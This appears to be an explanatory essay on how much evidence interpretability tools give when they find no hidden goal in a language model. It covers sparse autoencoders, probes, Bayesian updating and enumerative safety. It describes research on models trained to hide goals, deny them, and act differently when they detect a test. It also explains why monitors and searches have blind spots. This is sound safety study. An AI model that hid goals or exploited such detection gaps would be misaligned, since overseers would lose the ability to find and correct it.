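# What it shows when interpretability tools find no hidden goal in an AI system

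## Hidden goals, features and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. Researchers use its tools to try to work out which concepts are represented by the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Developers hope to use these tools in safety testing, because a model could behave well throughout a test and still have a goal that would lead it to behave badly later. Examining the model's internals might reveal such a goal even if questioning the model does not.

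Suppose two language models give the same answers in every test their developer runs, but only one has a hidden goal that would change its behaviour in some situation outside the tests. Researchers look inside both models for the difference and find nothing. How much the developer has learnt from this depends on what the search could have found.

A *hidden goal* is an aim that guides a model's behaviour in some circumstances but is not revealed by its behaviour under testing. A search has a *null result* when the searchers find nothing they judge to be a sign of a hidden goal. They may therefore report a null result even if they noticed something odd but decided it was harmless.

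### Why behaviour alone does not settle the question

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the difficulty as a problem of statistical identification. Two hypotheses about a model's aims are behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if both give the same probability to every possible combination of results. No rule for reading the results can then tell the hypotheses apart, even though they may imply quite different behaviour on inputs outside the tests.

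A model's behaviour may also depend on signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, some ordinary further training. It then complied perfectly when a prompt carried an explicit sign of evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent without the sign. This shows that such a model can exist, but not how often normal training produces one. Overfitting can also make a model sensitive to test cues without giving it any aim, and the tests can't distinguish this from strategy. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification needs evidence beyond inputs and outputs, for instance from a model's internals.

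*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some known property. Both models deny having the same hidden goal. One model's denial is true and the other's is a lie, but once the researchers remove the models' written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. They trained some on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on invented documents that describe it, then trained all of them further to rarely confess under questioning. Not all of these behaviours are hidden goals in the strict sense. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, whereas a secret loyalty to a country may surface only when a relevant subject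 comes up.

In both projects, the experimenters know the answer in advance. Nobody knows it for a model being prepared for release, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The Alignment Forum essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that it seems extremely hard to prove rigorously that a model contains no machinery for deception, since the searchers may have missed it.

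### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a series of layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of text, usually a single token in its context. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the geometry works the same way.

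Most of the numbers in the list do not each stand for one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron (a unit that computes one of the numbers) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who saw that neuron active would know very little about what the model was representing.

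Researchers therefore look for directions, which may run at any angle to the individual neurons. A *feature* is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one concept or variable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" leads to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Papers use the word "feature" differently. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it only for the strength, a number, and uses "concept" for the quality in the text.

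A layer with a thousand dimensions could hold at most a thousand features if every feature had to be perpendicular to every other. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A two-dimensional example shows how this can work, though with so few dimensions the angles are wider than "nearly perpendicular" suggests.

A layer that computes two numbers may have to represent three concepts, such as Arabic script, legal language and computer code. Elhage and colleagues show that for three features of equal importance, each rarely active, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle around the origin. For example, Arabic script could point along (1, 0), legal language along (−0.5, 0.87) and code along (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the activation by a concept's direction, number by number, and adding the products gives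 the reading for that concept. A text that contains only Arabic script has the activation (1, 0), which gives readings of 1 for Arabic script and −0.5 for each of the others. Networks commonly apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and this makes the readings exactly right.

Concepts that occur together distort each other's readings. A text with both Arabic script and legal language has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and each concept reads as 0.5, half its true strength. When all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as for a text with none of them. Elhage and colleagues call this distortion interference. It does little harm as long as most features are inactive most of the time, and it is smaller in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for a great many almost perpendicular directions.

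The same researchers trained tiny networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on invented data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones. The sparse autoencoder rests on two ideas that are still hypotheses for large language models: that they store concepts as directions, and that they store more concepts than they have dimensions.

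### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

With superposition, many combinations of features can produce the same activation. In the triangle above, the activation (1, 0) could come from Arabic script at strength 1, or from Arabic script at strength 2 with legal language and code at strength 1 each, since the extra arrows cancel. Researchers can narrow the choice by assuming that only a few features are active at a time, which favours the explanation with one feature over the explanation with three.

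A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network trained to rebuild each of a language model's activations from a few features in a large learned set, called its *dictionary*. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder on the recordings without telling it which concepts to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied an SAE to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, using the following computation.

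The encoder receives an activation **x** and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. For feature *i* it multiplies **x** by a list of learned weights **w**ᵢ, adds a learned constant *c*ᵢ, and replaces a negative result with zero:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + *c*ᵢ)

For any one token nearly all of these strengths come out as zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain. It multiplies each feature's direction **d**ᵢ by its strength, adds the results, and adds a bias **b**, a fixed list of numbers that is the same for every text:

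**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ

Here *m* is the size of the dictionary and **x̂** is the reconstructed activation. Every reconstruction includes the bias, so no feature has to represent what all activations share.

Training adjusts the weights, directions and biases to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

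The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiply each strength by the length of its direction inside the penalty. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

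Other designs limit the number of active features more directly. A TopK autoencoder, which Peng and colleagues describe as a common choice in recent work, sets all but the *K* largest strengths to zero instead of using a penalty term.

Even a dictionary with millions of features may not contain every feature the model uses. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations recorded from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

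Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for this kind of decomposition but settled on the autoencoder, partly because it copes with very large datasets. Their other reason was that a stronger algorithm might recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the language model cannot access. This matters when searching for a goal, because such features could play no part in the model's behaviour. An autoencoder resembles the model's own layers, so it should be about as good as they are at picking features out of superposition.

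### What the reconstruction misses

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines *reconstruction error* as the difference between an activation and the autoencoder's rebuilt version of it, **x** − **x̂**. This difference is a vector, a list of numbers that has a direction.

Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the bias is (0, 1), and one feature is active, with direction (1, 0). The encoder's weights for this feature are (1, 0) and its constant is −0.3, so the feature's strength is 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. The decoder computes (0, 1) + 2.7 × (1, 0) = (2.7, 1). The reconstruction error is (0.3, 0), whose squared length is 0.09. The activation's squared length is 9 + 1 = 10, so the reconstruction misses 0.09 out of 10, or 0.9%.

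A strength of 3 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but with λ at 0.6 the loss would be 0.6 × 3 = 1.80. At a strength of 2.7 the loss is 0.09 + 0.6 × 2.7 = 1.71, so training produces the smaller value. The penalty that keeps explanations short therefore makes the autoencoder understate the strength of a feature it has correctly found. Some reconstruction error arises this way even when the dictionary is missing no features.

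*Unexplained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses. Researchers compute it over a large sample of text by dividing the sum of the squared lengths of the reconstruction errors by the sum of the activations' squared distances from their average. The 0.9% above is a similar ratio for a single activation, but it uses the squared distance from zero, because a single activation's distance from its own average is always zero. Engels and colleagues call the unexplained variance "dark matter".

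### Labels, searches and probes

Training a sparse autoencoder produces directions and strengths but doesn't name them. A *feature label* is a short description that someone writes for a feature after looking at the texts that activate it. For each feature they discuss, Templeton and colleagues list examples from the twenty texts that activate it most strongly. For one feature in the largest dictionary, these examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which gives the feature its label. The same feature also responds more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, so the label describes its strong activations better than its weak ones.

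A feature's label can be supported by more than the examples that activate it most strongly. Bricken and colleagues labelled one feature "Arabic script" and found that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they set the feature to zero while the model was running, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This is evidence that the model uses the feature, and that the autoencoder had not merely picked up a pattern in the data.

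People can't label millions of features by hand, so language models write most labels. In the usual method, as Peng and colleagues describe it, a language model receives some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and names what the first group has in common. To check the label, a language model marks which new texts contain that concept, and the marks are compared with the feature's actual strength on each text.

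Once the features have labels, searching them is fairly simple. The sparse-autoencoder tool in *AuditBench* runs the suspect model on 50 general prompts, records the activations at one layer, and lists the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discards tokens whose features share no theme, since these are probably noise. An AI investigator can consult the remaining tokens and their features, and talk with the model, before it submits ten guesses about the implanted behaviour. An auditor of an ordinary model could follow much the same steps without knowing whether there was anything to find, and would report a null result if no label looked suspicious.

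A *probe*, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) for linear classifiers that they fitted to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network to take readings without changing it. The simplest probe multiplies the activation by a list of learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the property is present.

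To train a probe, somebody must first decide what to look for and collect examples with and without it. Peng and colleagues contrast probes, which take a known concept as input, with sparse autoencoders, which can reveal unknown concepts because they produce a list that nobody had to specify. They accept that when the concept is known, a classifier fitted directly to the activations tends to do better than one fitted to an autoencoder's features. One reason they suggest is that a reconstruction cannot hold more information than the activation it came from.

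A developer who does not know which goal to look for has no labelled examples of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore train their probes on lies in general. Their dataset holds 163,016 transcripts. In a typical one, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, a user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant replies yes or no. The transcript contains enough information to label that reply as honest or a lie. Their most complex probe, a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) that reads many tokens and six layers together, flagged 94% of the false denials from the pair of models described earlier and 3% of the honest denials. The probe detects that a model is stating something it represents as false, but it does not identify the goal. It also works only on statements, so someone first has to ask the model about its goals.

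## When a failed search is evidence of absence

If a search would very probably have found a hidden goal had there been one, finding none is a good reason to think there isn't one. Statisticians often warn that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and that warning applies to searches that had little chance of finding anything.

### Trials too small to find an effect

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if trials of equally good treatments would show one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A trial with few patients can easily miss this threshold even when one treatment is much better.

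One trial compared the drug octreotide with a procedure called sclerotherapy in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. Because it used a 5% significance threshold, it had the same chance if there was no difference. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely in both cases and was not evidence for either. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

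Altman and Bland describe a more harmful case. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, found a significant effect on deaths after a heart attack, but an overview that pooled the trials found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to recognize the benefit because most of the individual trials looked like failures. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) found that such misreadings were still common in leading journals.

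Treating every non-significant result as uninformative is also a mistake. *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (Perneger and Gayet-Ageron, 2023) examined 169 such results from trials published in 2021. For each result, it compared how well two hypotheses predicted the observed figure: that the treatment had no effect, and that it had the effect the researchers had planned for. The data favoured no effect by more than 100 to 1 in 52% of cases, and favoured the planned effect in 9%. For instance, a trial of surgery on unborn children with a hole in the diaphragm missed significance, but its result supported the planned effect about five times as strongly as no effect.

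When a search for hidden goals finds nothing, the searchers may have seen no odd features, or they may have seen some and dismissed them. Readers can judge the result better if they know what the searchers dismissed.

### Why a null result must count for something

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008), a reply to Sober, explains Sober's argument with the example of a fossil expedition. Biologists who want to know whether two species share an ancestor send people to dig for fossils of an intermediate form. The expedition is more likely to find one if the species do share an ancestor. Since the probabilities of finding one and not finding one add up to 1, common ancestry must also make not finding one less likely. Finding nothing is therefore evidence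 against common ancestry, though perhaps very slight evidence.

Sober also discusses a fishing example that shows when this reasoning doesn't apply. Suppose someone drags a net with ten-centimetre holes through a lake and brings up no fish. The net would catch no minnows even if the lake held thousands, so the empty net is no evidence about minnows. It may still be good evidence that the lake has no large pike.

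For hidden goals, the two probabilities are the search's *sensitivity*, the probability of a positive result if there is a hidden goal, and its *false-alarm rate*, the probability of a positive result if there is none. A null result is evidence of absence exactly when the sensitivity is higher than the false-alarm rate. If they are equal, as in the octreotide trial, a null result is no evidence either way.

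If the sensitivity is lower than the false-alarm rate, a null result makes a hidden goal more likely. This could happen if searchers flagged any model with many features about betrayal. They might flag a harmless model trained on a lot of spy fiction, but would pass a model that had learnt to suppress such features.

### The size of the update

Call the probability of a hidden goal before the search *p*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*. The probability that a model has a hidden goal and the search misses it is *p*(1 − *s*). The probability that it has no hidden goal and the search raises no alarm is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). After a null result these are the only two possibilities left. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds, meaning the probability that there is a goal divided by the probability that there isn't:

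odds after a null result = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*)

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of a hidden goal before the search. A probability of 10%, for example, means odds of 1 to 9. The search changes these odds only through the second fraction, which is the probability of a null result if the system has a hidden goal divided by the probability of a null result if it doesn't.

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal and a search has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag 45 of the 900 models without one and pass the other 855. How many of the 100 models with a hidden goal also pass depends on the search's sensitivity.

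| Sensitivity | Models with a hidden goal that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of a hidden goal after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 855 | 10% |

If a search that detects half of all hidden goals finds nothing, the probability that the model has one falls by slightly less than half. If the search detects only a fifth of them, the probability barely changes. To bring the probability down from 10% to 0.1%, the search would have to detect about 99.1% of hidden goals.

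The false-alarm rate matters much less than sensitivity for reading a null result. If it were 30% instead of 5%, 630 harmless models would pass, and with a sensitivity of 0.9, the probability of a hidden goal after a null result would be 1.6% instead of 1.2%. But the two rates are connected, because the searchers decide what to report. If they dismiss more of their odd findings as harmless, they raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real goals.

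Doctors use the same fraction, which they call the negative likelihood ratio, to interpret a negative test. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* gives it as (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, where specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. *Bayesian accuracy estimates for diagnostic tests to detect tuberculosis* applies it to captive bears in Cambodia and Vietnam. If a vet thinks a bear is 75% likely to have tuberculosis, a clear chest X-ray lowers the probability to 13%, but a negative result on one of the less sensitive tests, which look for the bacteria in fluid from the lungs or for antibodies in the blood, leaves it between 43% and 60%.

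*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested a language model that had been given a hidden objective in its instructions and told to keep it secret. When asked whether it had a hidden objective, the model consistently said no, so the sensitivity of asking was close to zero. A model with nothing to hide would also have said no, so the denial was no evidence that the objective was absent. After the model was trained to report on itself, it nearly always admitted to the objective, and models without one falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases. A denial from the trained model would be strong evidence that it had no hidden objective, at least of the kind that comes from instructions.

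### Disagreement about the sensitivity

Sober takes the maxim to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Strevens instead thinks the difficulty is that people can't agree how strong the evidence is. The probability of missing a fossil of an intermediate form depends on how the creature lived, whether its remains were likely to fossilize, and whether any fossils ended up where the expedition dug. Experts may reasonably disagree about all of these. They can then agree that finding no fossil is evidence against the intermediate form, but still not know whether to conclude that it never existed or that nobody has looked hard enough. Strevens considers agreement about which way the evidence points worthless without some agreement about how strong it is.

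If the expedition does find the fossil, these disagreements hardly matter. Nobody can dig up the remains of a form that never existed, so even a lucky find settles the question. But even a positive result from a search for hidden goals may not settle the question, because it could be a false alarm.

Strevens's point applies fairly strongly to interpretability. Two people may both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, then see the same search find nothing. If one believes the search had a sensitivity of 0.9 and the other believes it was 0.2, the first will end at 1.2% and the second at 8.6%. They could narrow the gap by testing the search on models known to have a hidden goal (positive controls).

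Someone who thinks the two figures are equally likely should use their average, 0.55, for a single search, which leaves a probability of 5.0%. The average is misleading for repeated searches.

### Why repeated null results level off

After one null result, a developer can run the search again on new texts. If every run had an independent chance of finding any hidden goal, the probability that one exists would shrink towards zero with each further null result. But a tool may be unable to detect some goals at all, however often researchers use it.

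Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal. Half of these goals are visible to the tool, which finds each of them 90% of the time, and the other half are invisible to it. For simplicity, suppose also that the tool never raises a false alarm. On average, one search finds nothing in 5 of the 50 models with visible goals, all 50 with invisible goals, and all 900 harmless models. For a model in which the search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls from 10% to 55 in 955, or 5.8%.

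A second run independently misses 10% of the 5 visible goals that the first run missed. On average half a model remains, and the probability falls to 5.3%. Further runs can lower it only slightly, because the 50 models with invisible goals pass every time and keep the probability from falling below 50 in 950, or just under 5.3%.

Treating ten null results as ten independent searches overstates the evidence against a hidden goal. Each run on its own has a sensitivity of 0.45, since it finds 45 of the 100 goals. Multiplying the odds by 0.55 ten times gives a probability of about 0.03%, but the true figure is more than a hundred times higher. After the first run, 50 of the 55 remaining goals are of a kind the tool can't detect, so further runs can find at most the other five.

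Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, used two years of failed searches to estimate where the aircraft lay after it crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. They multiplied the probability of each possible location by the chance that the searchers would have missed the wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is the rule above with no false alarms. The aircraft had to be somewhere, so each failure moved probability towards places nobody had searched. An AI system may have no hidden goal, so when a tool finds none, some of the probability moves to there being no goal and some to goals the tool can't see.

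Aircraft had flown over the area for almost six days before anyone saw debris. Stone and colleagues thought a working search was so unlikely to take this long that they assigned a 70% chance to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. Before rescaling, the failure to find debris could therefore not reduce a location's probability below 70% of its earlier value, however thoroughly the aircraft had covered that location.

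Ships had also spent 31 days listening for two underwater beacons, one on each of the aircraft's flight recorders. Stone and colleagues put the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 90%, and the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 80%. The ships therefore had a 92% chance of detecting at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently, and a 72% chance if they always survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues gave more weight to the second case and settled on 77%.

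Even that was too high. The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When French investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues think both beacons had probably failed, in which case further listening would not have found them. Because of doubts about the beacons, the team had also drawn a second map that assumed they were dead, which gave the right area a high probability. The 2011 search found the wreck within a week. That search used a different technology, which did not need working beacons (*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, 2014).

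### When a second tool helps

In the example with 1,000 models, a second tool that can detect only the same 50 goals adds no more than rerunning the first. It may find one that the first missed by chance, but the probability of a hidden goal still can't fall below about 5.3%. If the second tool instead finds 90% of the goals that the first can't detect, two null results leave 10 models with hidden goals among 910, or 1.1%. Most pairs of tools probably fall between these cases. For example, if the second tool can also detect half of all goals, independently of which ones the first can detect, two null results leave a probability of 3.3%. A quarter of the goals are then undetectable by either tool, so the probability can't fall below 2.7%.

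*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this. Mahran describes each monitor by the pairs of situations it can tell apart, and shows that adding a monitor improves a group only if it separates a pair that no other monitor in the group can. In this framework, a tool has a blind spot when it gives the same reading for two different internal states, because that reading can't show which state the model is in. Mahran assumes that a monitor either separates two situations or doesn't, so the result leaves out the gains from using an unreliable tool a second time.

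It is not always obvious how different two interpretability tools are. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer may have different dictionaries, but neither can find a goal that leaves no trace in that layer. A probe for lies might catch a goal that neither dictionary represents, if someone asks the model a question that leads it to lie about the goal. But the probe would also fail if it reads the same layer and the lie leaves no trace there.

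A long run of agreeing results can even be weaker evidence than a short one. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Roman pot found in Britain, which was made either there or in Italy. A chemical test of the clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, but 1% of pots come from workshops whose methods make the test come out "British" nine times in ten, wherever the pot was made. The first few "British" results increase the probability that the pot is British. After five in a row, the probability starts to fall back towards its starting value of 50%, because it becomes more and more likely that the pot came from one of those workshops.

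A search tool with a hidden fault could produce the same pattern. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault prevents the tool from ever reporting anything. Otherwise it has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and each run is independent. If the probability of a hidden goal starts at 10%, four null results lower it to 0.14%. But a working tool should eventually raise a false alarm, so a long unbroken series of null results suggests that the tool is broken. After 20 null results the probability rises to 0.3%, and after 50 it is 1.3%, the same as after the first. The effect would probably be weaker with real tools, since a tool that raises no false alarm on a model the first time is likely to raise none when run on it again.

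### Where people start

The rule determines how far to move from a starting probability, called the prior, but not what the prior should be. A doctor can often start with how common a disease is. There is no comparable figure for hidden goals, because nobody knows how many ordinary models have them.

Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% chance that a system has a hidden goal, another thinks there is a 50% chance, and both accept that the search has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A null result divides the odds of a hidden goal by 9.5 for both, which lowers the first person's estimate to 0.1% and the second's to 9.5%. If both would accept a risk of 0.1%, the first needs a search with a sensitivity of about 91%, and the second needs about 99.9%. The same null result could therefore reasonably satisfy one of them and not the other.

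In much of science, such differences fade as results accumulate. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models how a series of published experiments leads people to accept a claim as fact. In most versions of the model, people's initial beliefs have little effect on whether they accept a false claim. Those beliefs matter a lot only when the standard of evidence is weak and the experiments are very prone to error.

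Repeated null results from a tool with a blind spot don't bring people with different starting estimates into agreement. If the tool can't detect half of the possible hidden goals, someone who starts with a 1% estimate that the system has one will never get below about 0.5%, and someone who starts at 50% will never get below about 33%, no matter how many times they run the tool.

A report on a search can avoid part of this dispute by giving the sensitivity and false-alarm rate and letting readers supply their own prior. Some of the dispute remains, because the sensitivity also depends on which goals a model is likely to have. Suppose two people both start with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden goal, and agree exactly on which goals a tool can detect. One thinks these make up 90% of the likely goals, and the other thinks they make up only 10%. If the tool finds detectable goals 90%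 of the time and gives no false alarms, a null result should lower the first person's estimate to 2.1% and the second's to 9.2%. This is Strevens's objection again, and better measurements of the tool alone will not remove it.

### Four conditions for a successful search

When researchers search the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder, they will find a hidden goal only if all of the following are true, leaving aside lucky false alarms:

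1. The model represents the goal as a feature.
2. The dictionary has learnt that feature.
3. The feature is active on the inputs the researchers examine.
4. Someone recognises what the feature means.

Suppose a model is secretly loyal to some country. The loyalty might be spread across many small habits, with no single direction representing it. If there is such a direction, the dictionary may not include it. Even if the dictionary includes it, the search won't find it if all the test prompts are about cooking and arithmetic. And if the feature does become active, its label might be "diplomatic language", which few people would find alarming.

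Repeating the search helps with some of these problems more than others. New prompts may activate a previously inactive feature, and a second reader may question a label that the first accepted. Neither will help if the dictionary never learnt the feature. Finding it would require training a different dictionary or using another kind of tool.

The search's sensitivity is roughly the product of four probabilities, each the chance that one condition holds given that the earlier ones do. If each is 90%, the search finds about 66% of hidden goals, and a null result lowers a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal to 3.7%, assuming no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.1% would require each of the four probabilities to be about 99.8%.

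## Checking every feature of a model, and what that assumes

A search that covers only part of a model can miss a hidden goal in the rest. *Enumerative safety* is the aim of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. If the list were complete and every check were right, researchers would not have to estimate how likely they were to have missed a hidden goal.

### From "we did not find it" to "it is not there"

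Near the end of their study of toy networks, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought it would help to have "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". In logic, a universal quantifier means "for every". Showing that every feature in a model is harmless would show that the model has no harmful feature. An ordinary search only supports the claim that every feature examined is harmless, which doesn't rule out a harmful one elsewhere.

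*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why such a strong statement would be useful. Machine learning usually measures average performance, and a model that lies in one conversation in a million would still score very well. The claim "this model will never lie" is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training or testing. Nobody can test every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 tokens. A list of the model's features might have millions or billions of entries, but it would be finite. Olah suggests that researchers could, in some sense, cover all of a model's behaviour by going through the features that produce it.

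Suppose a model acts on a hidden goal only when a prompt mentions a particular shipping company. Testers who don't think of that company won't see the behaviour. A complete list of the model's features would still include the goal, so a reviewer could find it without knowing what triggers it. Elhage and colleagues therefore hope that listing every feature could catch "unknown unknowns", problems nobody thought to look for.

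A complete and reliable enumeration would have a sensitivity of 1, so a null result would lower the probability of a hidden goal to zero, whatever the prior. But the enumeration rests on assumptions about how models work. If there is a 10% chance that a hidden goal would take a form the enumeration can't capture, the sensitivity is at most 0.9. Assuming no false alarms, a null result then lowers a 10% prior to 1.1%, which is a large reduction but much weaker than a proof.

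Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says this research direction has a significant chance of not working. He adds that developers may care only about "deliberate" failures, and that it is very unclear how to define those.

### What a reviewer would have to check

Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that "there is no deceptive behaviour feature" isn't quite the claim they want. A model that knows about the world has to represent some unpleasant things. It couldn't summarise a spy novel without representing betrayal, or warn a customer about fraud without representing fraud. A complete list of any capable model's features would therefore include many that look alarming, and most would be there for innocent reasons.

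A more useful claim would be about what the model does with those features. For example, researchers might show that no feature for deception is part of the circuits that determine what the model tells its users. A *circuit* is a group of features, and the weights connecting them, that carries out a computation. Checking circuits is much more work than checking features, because two layers with 34 million features each have more than a thousand trillion possible connections between them. Most of these connections probably have no effect, but researchers would have to confirm this.

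If reviewers check only the features, the argument that a model with a clean list has no hidden goal needs four premises:

1. All of the computation that matters to the model's behaviour runs through features.
2. Researchers can list all of these features.
3. They can understand each feature alone.
4. Harmless features cannot combine into a harmful goal.

### Some features or all of them

Researchers often say that networks represent concepts as directions, a claim called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form of the hypothesis is that networks represent some of the variables they compute with as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all of them this way.

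There is good evidence for the weak form, including the directions for Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge described earlier. More examples like these would add little support for the strong form, because researchers find them with tools that look for directions. Such tools would find directions whether or not the model also used something else.

Elhage and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, which multiply numbers by weights and add up the results, and these operations can easily read a direction. They also built an example of a nonlinear representation and showed that a network with several layers could retrieve information from it. They suspect that such representations are generally inefficient, which would make them rare in trained networks, but enumerative safety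 requires a network to have none that could hold a dangerous goal.

The strong form could also fail because a system can follow a rule that it doesn't store anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point in the early 1980s in his essay "Styles of Mental Representation". *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains Dennett's three styles of representation. An explicit representation is physically present in a system, which can interpret and use it, as with a stored sentence. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

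Dennett's example of a tacit representation is a pocket calculator. An ordinary calculator holds explicit representations of the question, the answer and some interim results, but it stores neither the rules of arithmetic nor a table of sums. Its designers arranged the circuits so that the right answer comes out. Someone who listed everything it stores would not find "2 + 2 = 4", although it gets this sum right every time. If it looked up sums in a stored table instead, an engineer could find the entry for 2 + 2 and read it.

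Similarly, a chess player might always move the knight legally without having a stored statement of how knights move. Even a player who had one would need to know how to apply it to the board. If that knowledge were another stored rule, applying it would take a further rule, and so on without end, so at some point the player must simply be able to act as the rule requires. A neural network could likewise make legal knight moves through many small responses to patterns on the board. A list of its features might then include the knight's position and the squares it attacks, but no feature for the rule itself.

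Spitzer argues that tacit representations count as representations because they carry information about how to do something and have the function of carrying it. In a neural network, that information is in the weights, since changing the weights would change the moves. A complete account of the weights would therefore leave nothing out, but it would consist of billions of numbers that researchers can't interpret directly, which is why they turned to features.

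### Whether a complete list can exist

Features would be easiest to enumerate in a model without superposition where each neuron represented one feature. Researchers could then check the neurons one by one. If the model had no superposition but its features didn't line up with individual neurons, researchers could still find one feature, subtract it from the activations, and look for the next in what remained.

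Elhage and colleagues explain that superposition rules out this procedure. In the earlier triangle of Arabic script, legal language and code, subtracting the Arabic direction also removes part of the other two, leaving legal language at (0, 0.87) and code at (0, −0.87). These two cancel when added, so a text with both legal language and code looks the same as a text with neither.

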